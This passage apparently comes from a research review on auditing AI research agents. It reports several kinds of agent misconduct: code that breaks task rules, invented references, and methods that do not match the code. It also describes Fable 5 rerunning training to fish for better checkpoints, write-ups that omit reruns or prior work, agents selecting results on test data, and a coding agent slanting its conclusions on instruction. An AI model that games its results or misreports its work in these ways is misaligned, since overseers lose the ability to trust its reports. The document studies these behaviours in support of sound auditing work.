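The reviews that caught a problem mostly relied on the paper's text. In 63.3% of them, the reviewer noticed a contradiction within the paper, and in only 4.1% a mismatch between the paper and the code. A hard-coded success rate might not contradict anything in the paper, so a reviewer who only checks the text for contradictions is unlikely to find it.

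The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. Chen and colleagues did not count the problems that the reviewers found and FabScore missed, such as weak arguments or poor baselines. Reviewers also have no reason to comment on every table cell, and a language model decided which claims each review had covered. Even so, a favourable AI review is weak evidence that the code did what the paper describes.

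### Four checks on five research agents

FabScore's papers came from different projects on different topics, so the agents are hard to compare. The Chain-of-Evidence Integrity Audit by Meng and colleagues gave five agents the same five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between clouds. Each agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers per problem, 75 in total across the agents.

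The auditors checked a score by running the submitted program five times. They allowed a difference of up to 1% or three standard deviations, whichever was larger. They left out one of the five problems because its score depends on hardware speed. Language models voted on whether the code broke the task's rules and whether it matched the described method.

| Agent | Papers whose score reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
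|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

An agent may be reliable in one respect but not in another. DeepScientist's scores nearly always reproduced, but an auditor who tested only the scores would have missed that a fifth of its references did not exist and that two thirds of its papers described a different method from the one in the code.

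AutoResearchClaw did worst on methods because it writes the code and the paper in separate phases, and the component that writes the paper gets no information about how the program works. That component therefore made up plausible algorithms. One paper described an elaborate search procedure, but the code used a simple greedy rule that penalised certain network links.

The failures to reproduce scores often had more innocent causes. Some programs crashed in the audit because they needed helper files that existed only in the agent's environment. In other cases, the agent had used a slightly different version of the scoring program. A score that doesn't reproduce is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't in itself evidence that anyone made it up.

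Meng and colleagues built both the audit and ScientistOne, the agent with the best results. ScientistOne checks its drafts for several of the same faults before it finishes a paper, so its papers had already been screened for them. The researchers also had to adapt the other agents to the five problems, and for two agents this meant changing 16 to 19 source files. They advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the others on rule-breaking or methods because its design was poorly suited to the tasks. ScientistOne leads AI-Researcher on methods by only two papers.

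People verified all the failures that the audit flagged for scores, rules and references, but only a sample of the verdicts on methods. As with FabScore, these checks give more evidence about false alarms than about missed problems. The audit missed at least one problem. A DeepScientist program rearranged the values within each row of a table to inflate its score, which the audit counted as rule-breaking when AI-Researcher did it. The DeepScientist paper passed because only two of the five judges voted against it.

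### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven score failures, the agent took a real score from the wrong run. One paper reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation, an experiment that changes part of a method to see what that part contributes.

*Beyond fabrication* suggests that when a number is wrong, the agent has usually taken it from its own files and misreported what it measures. Of the 53 numbers its annotators marked as untraceable, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. The share was 81% after weighting for how the sample was drawn. Some papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of three. In another paper, a reported cost multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

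A simple search of the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A better program compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the files. It then repeats the comparison for ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if its match is good enough and better than the matches for all ten. An entropy of 0.8749 passed because a results file listed 0.87487 under a label for the same kind of entropy. Annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications.

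The same work has the most recent evidence on the best agents. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems and a language model checked every submission for integrity. Only 21 of 135 submissions passed. Checks that compared a paper's description of its method with the code failed 52% of the time, while checks for hard-coded values failed only 1% of the time. Crude shortcuts like BiCA's may be getting rarer, but the benchmark and FabScore differ too much to show a trend.

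One OpenAI agent, listed as astra-6, passed on 11 of its 15 problems, while six of the nine agents passed on none. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, apparently the same model, which is a reason for caution. But astra-6 also did better than the seven agents from other developers under the number-tracing program, which uses no language model. The program certified 76% of astra-6's numbers, compared with 8% to 17% for those seven. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the groups of agents in the same order on a sample of 30 submissions. It passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra did, so the ranking is more dependable than the pass rate.

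### Reading the code and running it

FabScore combines reading and running in a single verdict. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the two separate in their auditing system, ReAgent, so we can see what each contributes. They tested it on code and reports from AutoSOTA, an agent that tries to improve on the best published AI models.

ReAgent's static check turns each claim into a structured record of the method, data, settings and result, then looks for the code that corresponds to each part. The dynamic check runs the experiments and compares the output with the report. It may repair a file path or a software setting but may not change the method. The dynamic check has four possible outcomes: the result matches the report, the result does not match, a missing component blocked the check, or the result could not be reproduced.

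In the researchers' own manual audit, 33 of 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of those 33 contained a mismatch between the report and the code. Running the code once can't reveal such a mismatch, because the code produces the reported number using a method that the report doesn't describe. ReAgent's static check caught seven of the eight.

Reading the code alone has the opposite weakness, because code can match the described method without being the code that produced the reported number. Reading found no mismatch in 68 repositories, but only 25 of these also reproduced their numbers. Nobody could obtain the results of the other 43 from their code, in many cases because a program was broken or a file was missing.

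Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with Codex and with Static-Audit, which was adapted from an earlier auditing method. All three used GPT-5.4. The counts in the table follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| | Static-Audit | Codex | ReAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories with a mismatch that it flagged (of 28) | 28 | 19 | 23 |
| Repositories without one that it flagged (of 68) | 66 | 47 | 16 |
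| Accuracy of the static check | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| Accuracy of the dynamic check | – | 79% | 91% |
| Both verdicts correct | – | 35% | 71% |

ReAgent is clearly the best of the three, but its static accuracy of 78% is only seven percentage points above what an auditor would score by never flagging anything, because 71% of the repositories had no mismatch. Of the 39 repositories that ReAgent flagged, 16 had no mismatch. ReAgent is useful for deciding where a person should look first, but a flag alone is weak evidence against a paper.

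The 91% for the dynamic check also needs careful interpretation, because Shen and colleagues treated every outcome except a match as the same negative verdict. ReAgent therefore got credit for correctly finding that an experiment could not run, as well as for finding that it ran and gave a different answer.

### Claims that nobody can check

Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories and excluded 92 as unverifiable, which left the 96 they audited. Of those excluded, 79 had an unavailable dataset or trained model, ten had no source code, and three had no report. The researchers found mismatches in 28 of the 96, or 29%. The true share for all 188 could be anywhere from 15%, if all the excluded repositories were sound, to 64%, if none were. FabScore's 21.2% could likewise rise to 50.0% if every unverifiable claim were false.

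The missing cases are unlikely to be all good or all bad. In *Beyond fabrication*, annotators could trace most of the numbers that the program could not certify, 72% in one sample and 57% in another.

A blocked experiment can easily look like a false claim. One AutoSOTA report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained only 30.66 because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, probably saved by a failed download. ReAgent could run only the last part of the process, so it recorded the result as blocked, not as a mismatch.

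In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on one submission, Claude Code found code that seemed complete but no results, because the submission stored them elsewhere. It concluded that independent verification was impossible and rated the risk as high. It also criticized the submission on the grounds that models such as GPT-5 and o4-mini did not exist in OpenAI's public interface. Both were available by then, but Claude Code's knowledge was out of date.

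FabScore's instructions guard against this by letting the auditing agent call a claim fabricated only when visible code or output contradicts the paper. But a research agent that deleted its logs would have some of its fabricated claims judged unverifiable instead, which would lower its fabrication rate. Readers comparing agents should therefore look at the unverifiable rate and the share of claims that passed, as well as the fabrication rate.

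### Experiments that run but do not test the claim

A paper can match its code and logs and still rest on an experiment that could not have answered its research question. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases with ABE-Ralph, a system that guides an agent through reproducing a published paper and audits the result against the original. Before the work starts, the system lists the components, data, training, baselines and metrics the experiment needs.

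It then makes three checks. The first is whether the numbers match: the method should still beat the baseline if it did so in the original, and its score should be close to the published one. The second is whether the code and logs fit the logic of the original experiment. The third compares the program's structure with that of the published method to see whether any essential part is missing.

ABE-Ralph got 93% of 30 reproductions to run, but only 13 (43%) passed all three checks. The other 17 had at least one of five faults.

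| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent tested one of three required versions of an image generator and skipped the baselines |
| Undisclosed change of procedure | 6 | A pretrained summarisation model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch |
| Missing method | 5 | The agent replaced a text generator with a look-up of exact matches, which still reached the expected scores |
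| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | In a small run, simpler networks beat U-Net, the image-analysis network that the original paper proposed |
| Wrong labels in the results file | 2 | The scores were correct, but the agent stored them under unexpected names |

The wrong labels are clerical errors. The look-up table is a more serious fault because it removes what the experiment was meant to test.

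Many of the faults began with a practical obstacle, such as too little memory or time. An overseer who watched the agent shorten a run to fit the hardware would probably have approved, because a sensible engineer would do the same. Whether such a change matters depends on the claim. If memory runs out, ABE-Ralph lets the agent process fewer images at a time but not shrink them, because their resolution is part of the experiment.

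Yu and colleagues switched off the checks one at a time. The average quality score of the reproductions was 44.2 with all checks on, and it fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check and 5.5 without the check on the experiment's logic. The score rates the whole reproduction, so it doesn't show how many faults each check catches. But the order of the drops makes sense, because an agent can reach a plausible number in many ways unrelated to the claim.

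The U-Net case is the hardest for an audit of code and logs to catch. The program ran correctly and the simpler networks did score higher, so FabScore could mark every number in such a paper as verified. The mistake is concluding from a small run that U-Net has no advantage, when the advantage may appear only with more data and training.

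## Do the conclusions follow from results that check out?

A report's citations and numbers can all be correct while its conclusion claims more than they support. Scientists who checked reports by one agent, Kosmos, judged about 85% of its data analyses accurate but only 58% of its interpretations. In another experiment, changing an agent's instructions reversed its conclusions but barely changed its estimates.

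### The step from results to a conclusion

Suppose an agent sharpens X-rays from one hospital, then trains a program to detect pneumonia in them. It reports an accuracy of 91%, compared with a published 88% for the standard program. Both numbers check out, the first against the log and the second against the cited paper. The agent could still draw at least four conclusions that depend on more than these two numbers.

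| Step | Conclusion | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | The program detects pneumonia with 91% accuracy | Patients and X-ray machines elsewhere resemble this hospital's |
| Attributing cause | Sharpening improves accuracy | Nothing else that matters differed between the two programs, such as the length of training |
| Comparing with a baseline | The program beats the standard one | Both programs had the same test images and equal tuning, and the gap is larger than chance variation |
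| Claiming novelty | This is the first use of sharpening for this task | Nobody has done it before |

Checking the two numbers doesn't test the assumptions in the last column. Reports often leave such assumptions unstated, so an auditor who divides the text into claims finds no sentence to check. Novelty is especially hard to check because a citation can't show that earlier work doesn't exist, so the auditor has to search for a counterexample.

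The AI Scientist's energy-efficiency paper failed at the step from results to conclusions. Action oversight doesn't fill this gap either, since training a program and writing a sentence about it are both permitted. Rewording the conclusion often does. For example, "With sharpening, the program scored 91% on this hospital's X-rays" needs none of the four assumptions.

### Kosmos: better at analysis than at interpretation

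Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, alternating between data analysis and literature search. It then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge whether each was accurate. The paper gives only percentages, but the counts in the table fit them.

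| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpretation across results) | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the one in the table.

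The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analyses or literature searches, so the study measured whether the statements were true, not whether the cited evidence supported them. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as if they were scientifically valuable, and the evaluators noted that it tends to make claims that are too strong.

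One of the paper's seven showcase discoveries concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos analysed gene activity in mice of different ages. In older mice, this region's neurons showed lower activity in the genes for flippases, enzymes that keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. Genes that help immune cells consume other cells were more active. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons expose the fat, which acts as an "eat-me" signal, and that immune cells then remove the neurons.

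Mitchener and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same data, on a second mouse dataset and on human data, and the pattern largely held. But all three datasets measure gene activity, so none of them shows the fat on the outside of a neuron or an immune cell removing a neuron. The repeats strengthened the premises but did not test the causal step, yet the paper says that the discovery "establishes a novel mechanism".

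### Why experts rejected two agent-written papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later assessed whole papers. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a budget for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agent's papers as they would for a leading conference. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

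The experiments mostly held up. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. Subagents misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent caught each case before the final draft. Auditors who checked only the numbers would probably have found little wrong.

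The lower-scoring paper was about detecting changes in the kind of data fed to a prediction model. The agent tried six statistics calculated from the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that such signals offer no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because a few failures are little evidence about the signals the agent never tried. Nguyen also thought the paper largely repeated earlier work, despite its claim to novelty.

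The other paper was about controlling the persona a language model adopts. Its reviewer, David Africa, objected that the five main personality traits looked hand-picked, that one measure might be circular, and that the results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. During the project, the agent had compared its approach with a rival method given the same training budget, and this fairer comparison overturned what was then the paper's headline claim.

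Some of the reasons for rejection had nothing to do with inference, such as that both papers were hard to read and exceeded the page limit. There were also only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. That might have made them harsher, but the objection about six statistics is sound regardless. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, though newer models may do better.

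The agents' own reviews had raised many of the same objections, including the one about six statistics. But the agents gave the serious objections about as much weight as the many minor ones. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the data or methods. Because a weaker claim is easier to support, an agent can pass a claim audit this way and still produce a paper that nobody needs.

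The agents sometimes overstated unexciting results too, giving up their more marketable claims and then presenting weak negative results as substantive findings. In a survey before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators had instead expected the agents to cherry-pick results or search for significant ones.

### Write-ups that mislead by omission

Other agents overstated their successes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Humans had recently invented this method, and neither model had seen it.

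Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, that figure fell to 15%. The result of a baseline comparison can therefore depend heavily on what the researchers hold equal, in this case training time.

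Both models had also repeated training runs with almost no changes, which made a good score by chance more likely. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat the method's average by about 1.5 standard deviations. The logs show that both models recognised this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left out its own.

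Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so an auditor could approve every sentence and still misjudge what the models had achieved. To correct that mistake, the auditor would have to find out how many runs it took to get the best score, how well the method did without its new component, and which existing methods it resembled.

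The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention, but their write-ups had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, and its write-up omitted that the method was based on existing work. In Fable 5.1's write-up, the main claimed novelty was a change that contributed little to the score.

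### The same estimates, the opposite conclusion

In most of these cases it is hard to separate bad inferences from bad experiments. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) could do so in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* because they recorded an agent's estimates and its final verdict in every run. Their question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data.

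Two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each did the full analysis 20 times under neutral instructions. Each did another 20 runs with instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. A negative estimate means more immigration goes with less support for social policy, as the hypothesis predicts.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to confirm | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to confirm |
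|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were negative and statistically significant | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The small rises in the first row are within the margin of error. Claude Code's estimates barely moved, but its verdict changed almost completely. Codex changed little on either measure. In a third set of runs, the instructions said only that the agent was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis. This had much less effect, with Claude Code giving a favourable verdict in 5 of 20 runs and Codex in 4 of 20.

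An auditor who matched every coefficient to the code would have found no difference between an honest Claude Code run and a slanted one. Action oversight could also miss the slant, because the agent was doing what its user had asked. An auditor can detect it only by comparing the verdict with the whole set of estimates. Under neutral instructions, about three quarters of those estimates were not statistically significant.

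Alizadeh and colleagues say that the change came from leaving out decision rules, which set in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained a section with an explicit rule, and none of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. Under the confirming instructions, 8 plans contained such a section.

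But their counts also show that a written rule was a poor safeguard. Since 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 lacked a rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have supported it. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule fell from 10 to 2, so Claude Code may often have written a rule and then ignored it. An auditor should check that the conclusion applies the rule, not just that the plan contains one.

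The experiment covers one question and uses a blunter instruction than most users would give. The paper also describes that instruction inconsistently. Its results section quotes the request to select matching results, but its methods section describes an instruction to audit an earlier study that had found no effect. Human conclusions also follow only partly from the estimates behind them. Across the 73 human teams, the share of test results that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

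### A ledger for conclusions

An auditor who finds a gap between results and conclusion needs a way to record how far the results support the conclusion. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) proposes a ledger with four entries for each conclusion: the claim, the evidence, a verdict, and the boundary within which the verdict holds. Alzahrani tried it on an investment agent in a simulated market that switches between growth, stagnation and crisis. The agent contains no language model, but the format would suit any conclusion drawn from experiments.

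| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the investment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence backs the claim inside its boundary | Knowing the market's true state can improve returns for a given risk |
| Unsupported | The evidence conflicts with the claim, or the inference needs a condition that isn't met | The agent's built-in check guarantees good decisions |
| Unresolved | The experiment can't tell the possible explanations apart | Errors in recognising the market's state cost the agent money |
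| Not evaluated | Nobody ran an experiment | The agent withstands an attack on the component that enforces its limits |

The unresolved example comes from an experiment in which Alzahrani gave the agent the market's true state in place of its own guess. The Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility, rose by 0.041 ± 0.153, so there was no clear effect. The guesses may have been good enough, but the next component in the chain made little use of the information it received, which could also have hidden any benefit. A two-way audit would have to label the claim that the guesses were good enough as supported or unsupported, and either label would mislead.

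In the supported example, knowing the market's state was worth only 0.07 ± 0.08 when the investor could only switch between two fixed portfolios, but 0.28 ± 0.08 when the investor could choose a separate portfolio for each state. A report that gave only the first result and concluded that the information was nearly worthless would have generalised from a restricted test.

The same format works for a conclusion that Kosmos overstated. Cooling protects mouse brains from injury. To find out which changes might explain this, Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos measurements of small molecules from 17 mouse brains. For the 15 most affected molecules, its estimates nearly matched those of the human team that had collected the data. In the cooled mice, several nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) had increased, while some of the parts that cells recycle to make them had decreased.

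Cells can make nucleotides by recycling parts (salvage) or from scratch (de novo synthesis). Kosmos found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the raw materials for de novo synthesis. It therefore ruled out de novo synthesis and concluded that salvage had increased.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several nucleotides rose and their recyclable parts fell | Measured levels, which a human analysis matched | Supported | These mice, 30 minutes after the treatment began |
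| Salvage increased | The direction of the changes, and earlier studies of salvage in cold or oxygen-starved tissue | Unresolved | The pattern fits salvage, but the data contain no rates |
| De novo synthesis did not contribute | No strong correlation with its raw materials | Unsupported | A test would need measurements over time |
| Salvage is what protects the brain | None in this dataset | Not evaluated | A test would have to change salvage and measure injury |

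An audit of the numbers would have passed this report with an excellent score, but the third claim fails because the data only show the levels of molecules at one moment. A molecule can be plentiful because cells make it faster or because they use it up more slowly, and these data can't distinguish the two. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion about de novo synthesis is not definitive.

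The ledger still depends on the auditor's judgement. By Alzahrani's definitions, the third claim could also count as unresolved, because the experiment can't distinguish between the explanations. "Unsupported" seems the better verdict because Kosmos wrote that it had ruled something out. Alzahrani also built the agent under audit, so the study doesn't show whether two independent auditors would fill in the ledger the same way.

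### How small errors add up

A conclusion often needs many premises to be true at once. If it needs *n* independent premises and each is true with probability *p*, then:

Chance that all premises hold = *p*ⁿ

If 20 premises are each 95% reliable, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average one of the 20 is false, but one may be enough to undermine the conclusion. To be 95% sure of all 20, an auditor would need each premise to be about 99.7% reliable. The last column of the table uses the accuracy of Kosmos's data analyses.

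| Premises needed | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 85.5% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 46% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 21% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 4% |

This offers another explanation for Kosmos's weaker syntheses. If each one rested on three or four data analyses, all of its premises would be correct about 62% or 53% of the time, close to the 57.9% of syntheses that the scientists judged accurate. Errors in the premises could therefore account for the whole gap, even if Kosmos reasoned perfectly from them. The evaluators' complaint about excessively strong claims suggests that its reasoning was imperfect, but the percentages alone can't show whether it was.

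The formula fails when premises share a source of error. A typical Kosmos discovery contains 25 claims that come from only eight or nine runs of Kosmos's component agents. If one run misreads a column of data, every claim that depends on that column may be wrong. In the extreme case, where 20 premises are either all true or all false, they are all true 95% of the time instead of 36%. The average number of false premises is still one, because all 20 are false the other 5% of the time. When claims share errors in this way, an auditor with little time would do better to check one claim from each run than many claims from the same run.

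Shared errors also make agreement less convincing. In one Claude Code run under the confirming instructions, the agent declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. If each direction were an independent coin toss, 16 or more would point that way about once in 1,500 tries. But all the estimates came from the same set of surveys, so one peculiarity of the data could have pushed most of them the same way. Similarly, when Mitchener and colleagues had the same analysis agent test a Kosmos finding five times on the same data, five agreements were much weaker evidence than five independent studies would have been.

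The formula also assumes that the conclusion depends on every premise. If either of two independent lines of evidence would be enough to support the conclusion, and each is 80% reliable, there is a 96% chance that at least one holds. Two reports with the same number of false claims can therefore deserve very different levels of trust, depending on which claims their conclusions need.

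## How much more does an auditor find with the full research record?

An auditor with the logs and code finds far more flaws than one with only the paper. In the most direct comparison, an auditor did about as well as chance with the paper alone and was right about three quarters of the time with the full record. A later test with a stronger auditor and simpler errors showed a much larger gain. Auditors still miss flaws that are plainly in the record.

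### Four flaws that a paper can hide

Machine-learning researchers normally train a method on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation data) to choose between methods, and keep the test data for one final check. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined whether two open-source research agents, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, respect such norms. They looked for four flaws:

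- Inappropriate benchmark selection: the agent tests its method on datasets that make it look good.
- Data leakage: information from the test data gets into the training.
- Metric misuse: the agent reports the measure that flatters its method, not the one that fits the goal.
- Post-hoc selection bias: the agent tries several methods on the test data and reports only the best result.

The researchers invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, because the language models might have seen a familiar task's data and best solutions in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted only if it meets all the conditions of a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". The agent has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Since the researchers controlled the rules and the labels, they could design a separate test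 for each flaw.

To test benchmark selection, the researchers asked the agents to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. The datasets had random five-letter names, so the only clue to their difficulty was the best previous score on each. When AI Scientist-v2 could see those scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, whose order changed at random from run to run. A reader who sees only four datasets in a paper can't tell that there were 16 others, or that the agent chose by position.

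For data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. This limits even a program that has learned the rule perfectly to a score of 80% or 70%, so a much higher score is suspicious. Neither agent turned out to have trained on the test data. But AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs, three times with a score of 100%, because it had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one. Agent Laboratory also used a partial or made-up dataset in 2 of 20 runs. One of these scored 71% against a limit of 70%, while the other stayed below the limit and would have passed a check of the score. Agent Laboratory disclosed neither change in its papers, and AI Scientist-v2 sometimes failed to disclose its changes too. In ordinary research nobody knows the highest possible score, so even the 100% might not have raised suspicion.

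The test for metric misuse used two invented accuracy measures. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours, and neither is better. The researchers then mislabelled test items so that one measure came out lower. The agents chose between the measures arbitrarily and did not systematically favour the higher one. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it was lower. AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as F1 or the training loss.

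The clearest flaw was post-hoc selection. Both agents have a component that compares candidate experiments and picks one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave it sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score. A component that ignored the test data would have made the same choices as before.

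| Candidate chosen | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

If an agent chooses this way, the test score in its paper is the best of several tries and probably too high. Both agents date from 2025, and newer models might choose benchmarks and metrics more sensibly. A better model wouldn't necessarily remove the selection bias, though, because these agents are designed to give the test scores to the component that makes the choice.

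### The same projects with and without the record

Luo and colleagues then built a set of 200 projects for each flaw, half of which contained it. The auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each project as having the flaw or not. It did this from the paper alone, and also from the paper, logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, full record | Flawed projects caught, full record | Sound projects flagged, full record |
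|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so this auditor did little better than chance with the paper alone. Adding the record improved results for every flaw, but the auditor still flagged 30% of sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would catch about 78 of them and also flag 270 sound ones, so only 22% of the flagged projects would be flawed. That is twice the 11% with the paper alone, but a person would still have to check every flagged project.

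The gain may also be smaller for flaws that agents produce on their own. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. They don't mention editing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, an auditor with only the paper could not have found the leak, and an accuracy near 50% was inevitable. The gains were 34.5 percentage points for leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse. They were 15 points for benchmark selection and 16.5 for post-hoc selection, both of which the agents produced without help.

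Luo and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for each of the four comparisons. If each comparison covers 200 projects, at least two of those p-values are wrong, because the published accuracies give about 0.002 for benchmark selection and 0.001 for post-hoc selection. Both gains are still unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers believe that logs help most with benchmark selection, metric misuse and post-hoc selection, and that code helps most with leakage. This is plausible, because a log lists the experiments the agent left out of the paper, and code shows which data went into training. But the published results don't include a condition with logs alone or code alone, so they don't show how much each contributed.

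The 51.4% and 74.0% come from the 2025 preprint. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 53.7% and 81.5%, citing the journal article, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), which PNAS published in October 2026. The gain is 28 points in the newer figures and 23 in the older ones, but the conclusion is the same in both versions.

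### Altered claims in three research records

A test from November 2026 used much newer models and a different kind of error. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent of the same name that investigates one hypothesis per round. The agent divides each round into queries and saves the question, a short report on the answer and, where relevant, a snapshot of the code for each one. Separate "audit agents" can search this record, answer a scientist's questions about it and repeat analyses.

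The researchers compared DiscoveryAgent's record with those of Kosmos and of a general coding agent that ran in a loop. All three agents had written programs that classify variable stars by how their brightness changes. The researchers took 50 claims from each agent's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor then had to identify the altered claims and cite evidence from the record.

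With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, F1 on DiscoveryAgent's claims was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it. Missing one of the 25 altered claims and raising one false alarm would give 0.96, so the auditor with the record found nearly all of them. Without the record, it scored well below the 0.667 it would have got by flagging all 50 claims. It most likely flagged very few. Catching four altered claims and raising one false alarm, for example, would give 0.267. An inflated score usually looks as believable as the real one, so an auditor with only the report has little reason to flag it.

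Without the agents' records, the auditor's F1 was 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. The records helped with these agents too, but audits of both still scored below those of DiscoveryAgent. The gap was wider when the auditor ran on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna than when it ran on Sol. With DiscoveryAgent's record, Terra and Luna did almost as well as Sol, so a well-organised record may partly make up for a weaker auditor.

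Several of the misses came from evidence that was in the record but hard to find:

- The researchers had raised Kosmos's figure for the data's coverage in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the summary of the dataset merely pointed to another file that contained the true value.
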